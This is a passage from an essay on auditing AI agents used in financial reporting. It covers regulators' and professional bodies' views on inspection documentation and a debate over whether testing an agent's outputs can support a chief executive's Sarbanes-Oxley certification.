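AI and private equity's role in accounting were the top concerns in dozens of comment letters earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Audit firms mostly wanted guidance on AI in their own work. The Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to provide timely advice. The Federal Housing Finance Agency asked for more attention to fraud risks and to management's review of controls. This request is more relevant to agents, because a review may consist of approving an agent's summary.

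The accounting firm RSM wanted inspectors to focus more on auditors' judgment in critical areas and less on documentation formalities. Audit firms prefer lighter inspections, but the strictness of inspections also affects companies that use agents. If inspectors demand a record of every prompt and setting, auditors will demand the same from their clients, and using an agent may cost more than having a clerk do the work. But auditors have less reason to question a client's agent if inspectors accept too little documentation.

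CalCPA describes inspection findings about auditors' own tools. Some firms used AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they handled false alarms. The missing documentation was a deficiency even if the AI's results were right. An auditor who has received such a finding seems likely to ask clients for similar records about their agents.

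Dusza told the June conference that prescriptive SEC guidance would be hard to write while AI is changing so fast, but that SEC staff might issue reminders and questions for companies to consider. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, which writes standards for audits of private companies, is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*. The stated aim is to promote effective use of technology and audit quality, so the guidance may focus more on auditors' tools than on clients' agents.

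### Whether testing results is enough

Alex Li argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act assumes that people design, operate and monitor controls, that the company can identify who operates them, and that someone can reconstruct the evidence. If an important part of financial reporting depends on an agent whose decisions are opaque, variable or impossible to reconstruct, Li argues, the chief executive's certification may provide weaker assurance, because the chief executive would be vouching for a process that nobody fully understands.

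FEI replies that a company can test what the system produces without understanding how it works inside. Companies already treat people this way. An auditor can't see why a clerk rejected an invoice, and the clerk's explanation may be wrong or dishonest, so the auditor checks the documents and repeats the work. Companies also rely on accounting software whose code few chief executives could explain.

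The reply works well against the objection that agents are opaque. If the agent catches all 299 faulty invoices in a well-designed test, the company has good evidence of how it performs on such invoices, even if nobody can explain how the model recognized them. This is consistent with the rule that error-free accounts don't show that a control works, because the company has tested the control directly.

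Variation is harder to deal with, but it can be measured with larger samples and repeated runs. The company has to repeat the tests when the agent changes, and even then the tests reveal little about attacks nobody has thought of. A new attack can fool a clerk too, but a clerk probably wouldn't make the same mistake on every invoice within an hour, as an agent could.

Li's strongest argument concerns decisions that nobody can reconstruct. If an agent approves a payment and the company keeps neither the original invoice nor a record of the agent's permissions, an auditor may be able to see that money left the bank, but not whether the company owed it or whether the agent was allowed to send it. A good score on test invoices can't replace those records. An officer who certifies such a process does so without enough evidence. With the original documents, a reliable log and recent tests, an officer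 may know more about the agent than most officers know about their clerks.

Testing outcomes also works badly when the correct answer isn't known until much later. An agent might estimate how much of this year's customer debt will never be paid, and the company may not learn the true amount until long after its annual report is due. COSO recommends comparing earlier forecasts with what happened, but by then the company may have replaced the model that made them. For these estimates, an officer needs a person who can examine the assumptions and defend the figure without relying on the agent's answer.
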